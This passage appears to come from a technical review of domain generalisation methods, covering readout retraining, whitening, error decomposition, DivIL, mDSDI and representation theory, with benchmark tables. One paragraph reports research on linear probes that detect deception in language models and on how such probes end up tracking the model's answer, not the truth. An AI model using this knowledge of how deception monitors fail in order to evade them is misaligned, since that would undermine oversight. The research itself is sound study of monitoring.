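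The cheating readout beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the environments, but fell about 5 points short in a few cases. The same kind of readout did not do well on the ImageNet features from before ERM training, so its success didn't come only from having thousands of features to choose from.

To look for a better readout without cheating, Rosenfeld and colleagues developed a method called DARE. It whitens the features in each environment, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, DARE then finds one readout $\beta$ for $K$ classes by solving

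$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}Z,\,Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1K\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the average image of each environment to get the same probability for every class, so that a shift in the average does not affect predictions. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training environments' rescalings. The figures below are averages over left-out environments, and all methods used the same frozen features.

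| Dataset | ERM | ERM with environments weighted equally | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that IRM does better against ERM here than when it trains a whole network, and suggest that it may learn worse features or be hard to optimise in deep networks. However, weighting the environments equally scores within half a point of IRM on every dataset, so the invariance penalty seems to contribute very little. DARE's largest gain is about 3 points, so without data from the new environment, the methods missed most of the improvement from cheating.

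### Why a new readout helps

Later work found that retraining the readout could help even when the new data had the same imbalance between groups as the training data, which some researchers called a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards one point. Features of images held out of training would not shrink like this, so a readout trained on them might be better. But the team found no sign of collapse within the usual length of training on the four datasets above.

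The evidence supported a simpler explanation based on group balance. A new readout did no better than ERM when trained with the original group balance, but improved greatly with a better one. Automatic feature reweighting appears to manage without group labels. It gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $p=0.05$ counts 37 times as much as one with $p=0.95$. On Waterbirds, birds on the wrong background are more likely to have a low $p$, so the weights partly balance the groups. The learner still needs some evidence of which examples contradict the shortcut, and here it comes from the original model's mistakes.

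The scale of the features also affects the readout, because training usually favours small weights (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*). If a shortcut's values are five times as large as a stable feature's, the readout needs only a fifth of the weight for the same effect, so the penalty on squared weights is 25 times smaller. Whitening all the features together removes the shortcut's advantage.

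In their simulation, the stable feature identifies the label almost perfectly, while a shortcut on five times the scale matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in the new environment. An ordinary readout relies on the shortcut and memorises the exceptions using the many features that are pure noise. For a large problem with more noise features than examples, their theorem implies that after whitening, the shortcut contributes only about 2% as much as the stable feature, whatever the shortcut's original scale. They also report improvements on standard benchmarks without using group labels. But whitening can't identify which feature is stable. In the coloured-digit task, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a readout trained on whitened features could still rely more on colour.

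### When the features are the bottleneck

Information can become hard to use before it reaches the readout. Many image networks average their features over all positions, which mixes the features of a bird, for example, with those of the background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) retrains this step on a small balanced set so that the network can give some positions more weight, and reports improvements on all its datasets.

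*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a clearer case of missing features. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned about cities on a map. After further training on a new task, its generalisation score was 0.17. When the researchers added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activations throughout training, the score rose to 0.90. With shuffled coordinates, which still gave each city its own consistent vector, the score stayed at 0.17. The network therefore lacked the correct geometry, which suggests that a new readout alone would not have been enough.

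### Splitting the error into four parts

Galstyan and colleagues combine these comparisons into one calculation. It uses the following four errors:

- $E_{\text{train}}$: the model's error in the training environments
- $E_{\text{own}}$: the error in the new environment with the best readout for that environment alone
- $E_{\text{shared}}$: the error in the new environment with the best single readout for the training and new environments together
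- $E_{\text{new}}$: the model's actual error in the new environment

The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{train}} + (E_{\text{own}}-E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{shared}}-E_{\text{own}}) + (E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{shared}}).$$

A large $E_{\text{train}}$ usually means that the features are not informative enough even in training. If $E_{\text{own}}$ is much larger than $E_{\text{train}}$, the features are less informative in the new environment than in training. A large gap between $E_{\text{shared}}$ and $E_{\text{own}}$ means that the features are informative in the new environment but need a different rule there, which is typically a failure of predictive invariance. If the actual error is much larger than $E_{\text{shared}}$, some rule works in all the environments, but training produced a different one.

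The coloured digits show why the distinction matters. A network that keeps only colour and one that keeps the whole image but follows colour both have a 90% error in the test environment. The flip rates give this breakdown, in percentage points:

| Part of the error | Colour only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Error in training | 15 | 15 |
| Change in informativeness | −5 | −5 |
| Cost of sharing one readout | 80 | 15 |
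| Cost of choosing the wrong readout | 0 | 65 |
| Total in the test environment | 90 | 90 |

A new readout trained on all three environments would reduce the second network's error to 25%, but it couldn't help the first.

Galstyan and colleagues trained networks on another version of the coloured digits, in which every environment gives each digit its own random colour. Nearly all methods, including ERM, produced features that matched across the training environments but differed in the unseen one. The features still separated the digits within each environment. The error in the unseen environment was nevertheless usually above 80%, because the readout didn't fit or no single readout worked across environments. The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the environment, which had an error of 9% at the right penalty strength.

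On the tumour images of Camelyon17, for the models that did well, most of the error in a new hospital came from features that no longer separated tumour from healthy tissue. During training, even with ERM, the features of images from different hospitals became more alike, and their ability to separate the classes at new hospitals became erratic.

Galstyan and colleagues then froze a network that had learned general features from ImageNet without labels, and trained only a readout. With ERM, the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 8.1% for IRM on the same frozen features and 28.7% for an ERM network trained from random weights. The frozen features differed clearly between hospitals, so matched features weren't necessary for a low error. The two ERM networks also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show that increasing the similarity of features between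 hospitals caused the higher error. Galstyan and colleagues call that link unclear.

### A retrained readout can also mislead

Researchers use linear readouts on the internal activations of language models to detect deception. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, a readout could track either the truth or the model's answer, because the two always match. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem in four models. Outside their training domain, the readouts had an average AUC of 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

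Despite this result, the models still represented the truth for at least one variant of the prompt. The researchers compared a readout retrained for that variant with one they had kept fixed. Both were perfect on held-out examples of the kind used for training, but on the same harder cases the retrained readout had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. The retrained readout had learned to track something other than the truth. When two features coincide in a new readout's training data, poor performance on other data doesn't show that the representation lacks the stable feature.

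### Stable features that a penalty discards

Invariance training can itself remove information that a model needs. In the extreme case, strong penalties make accuracy collapse. *DivIL* describes a milder form called over-invariance, in which a model keeps some stable features but discards others that it needs in new environments. Suppose a cow's head and its legs each identify it in every training photograph. A model that uses only the head loses no accuracy in training, but it fails on photographs from a new camera where the head is cut off.

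To look for this effect, the researchers simulated eight stable features and eight shortcuts, and trained small networks with IRMv1 and V-REx. They measured how strongly the representation responded to each group of stable features with all other inputs set to zero. The responses differed widely, and some were weak. However, the two classes were centred at +10 and −10 on every stable feature, and two of these features had a standard deviation of 0.1. Either of those two alone determines the label, so a network might not use the others and still incur no invariance penalty.

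DivIL adds a contrastive loss to the usual objective. This loss makes the features of two randomly altered copies of the same example similar and those of different examples dissimilar, which encourages the network to keep details that distinguish individual examples. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda L_{\text{invariance}}+\beta L_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

DivIL also sets a fixed share of the feature coordinates to zero when calculating the contrastive loss, to encourage more varied features.

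On the original coloured digits, the gains in test accuracy were small. IRM rose from 65.3% to 66.4%, V-REx from 67.1% to 67.5%, and Fishr from 69.2% to 69.3%, all within or close to the variation between runs. Adding DivIL to an existing invariance method raised the AUC by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all six tests of predicting molecular activity.

The largest gain on ordinary text came from judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on text from new sources was 54.7% for ERM and 59.2% for DivIL. It was 57.1% with the contrastive loss but no invariance loss, and 56.6% with the invariance loss alone. The contrastive loss thus helps even when there is no invariance penalty to correct. These results support keeping more varied features, but they are weaker evidence that invariance penalties had discarded stable features.

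Another way to preserve information is to require that a decoder can reconstruct the input from the features. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, prove that an encoder with a small enough reconstruction error in the new environment must keep most of the input's information about the label there. They also prove that relaxing the reconstruction requirement never makes alignment harder, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that no encoder can achieve both perfect reconstruction and perfect alignment. If two environments have identical data, for instance, an encoder that copies the input achieves both. Reconstruction also preserves the background as well as the bird, so the readout can still use either one.

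### Richer features and useful differences

A network may lack a feature because it could fit the training data without it. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained the same network several times from different random starting weights and joined the learned representations. The separate networks performed similarly, and joining them added little information about the original task. But when the task or the distribution changed, the joined representation did substantially better than a single network of the same total size. The separate runs had therefore learned different features, some of which became useful only after the change.

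Features that vary between environments can also be worth keeping. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of classifying dogs and fish in sketches and photographs. Only the photographs have backgrounds, so a method that matches features between the two would discard the sea behind a fish, even though the sea would probably help to identify fish in a new set of photographs.

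Bui and colleagues' method, mDSDI, trains one encoder to hide the environment and another to reveal it, and penalises correlation between the two sets of features. It also repeatedly holds out part of the training data and adjusts the environment-specific features to work on that part. To test the method, they made digit images with coloured backgrounds. In each training environment, every digit had its own background colour. In the new environment, each digit had a background colour it had already had in one of the training environments.

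| Features used | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Matched features only | 65.7% |
| Environment-specific features only | 70.7% |
| Both, without the held-out adjustment | 80.4% |
| Both, with the adjustment | 89.7% |

The design guaranteed that backgrounds would remain useful. If the new environment had swapped the backgrounds between digits, the same features would probably have hurt performance. On the ordinary coloured digits in DomainBed, where the correlation between colour and label does reverse, mDSDI averaged 52.2%, almost the same as ERM. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for when environment-specific features hurt.

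### What a readout needs in order to transfer

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, asked which representations guarantee that a readout trained in one environment will work in another. They assume that one rule for predicting the label from the full input is best in all environments, and that this rule's full range of predictions occurs in each of them. The training environment also supplies unlimited data. Under these assumptions, a representation is optimal exactly when it meets two conditions:

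- It keeps enough information for a single readout to predict as well as possible in all environments.
- The set of values that the features can take, known as their support, is the same in every environment.

Matching the support is a much weaker condition than marginal invariance. The perfect disease marker violated marginal invariance because the two hospitals had different disease rates, but both of its values occur at both hospitals, so its support matches.

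The support matters, for example, when the representation also records which hospital's scanner took the image. A readout trained at hospital A has no training examples with hospital B's scanner value, so it can be perfect at A and still reverse every diagnosis at B. Removing the scanner value rules this out. The guarantee covers even the worst readout that is perfect at A, although an ordinary linear readout may behave sensibly on new scanner values. The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured digits, because the best rule for the full image changes when the relation between colour and label reverses.

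Ruan and colleagues prove that a learner can't reliably meet both conditions without knowing something about the new environment. For every new environment where a learned representation beats a constant one, there are many others where it does worse. They illustrate this on PACS by training readouts to fail on the target style while still fitting the source style. The average log loss on the target was 0.8 when the encoder had learned from all four styles, and 4.2 when it had not seen the target style.

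Captions may supply some of the missing knowledge, because a photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP performs well on new styles. To test whether an explicit penalty would help further, they froze CLIP and trained extra layers on top of it, with and without a penalty on how much the features reveal about the environment within each class. The last row of the table shows how the larger version of CLIP performed when the extra layers were also trained on the target environment.

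| Representation | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP | 90.3% | 70.6% | 29.6% | 47.7% |
| Smaller CLIP, extra layers | 91.2% | 70.6% | 36.4% | 46.8% |
| Smaller CLIP, extra layers and penalty | 92.0% | 71.9% | 36.2% | 48.8% |
| Larger CLIP, extra layers and penalty | 94.9% | 80.0% | 40.6% | 53.7% |
| Larger CLIP, also trained on the target | 97.2% | 86.3% | 76.5% | 66.7% |

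The penalty raised the smaller network's average accuracy, including VLCS, by about 1 percentage point over the extra layers alone. The gain on VLCS was also 1 point. Ruan and colleagues chose the settings using the target environment, so the gain might be smaller in practice. They also applied the penalty to DINO, which was trained on images without captions, and DINO reached only 76.1% on PACS. This fits their explanation, but DINO and CLIP were also trained on different images.

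The gap between the last two rows is largest, at 36 points, for the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita. Since CLIP stayed frozen in both cases, its features must have contained much of the information needed to recognise the animals. The extra layers learned to use that information only when their training included examples from the new camera.
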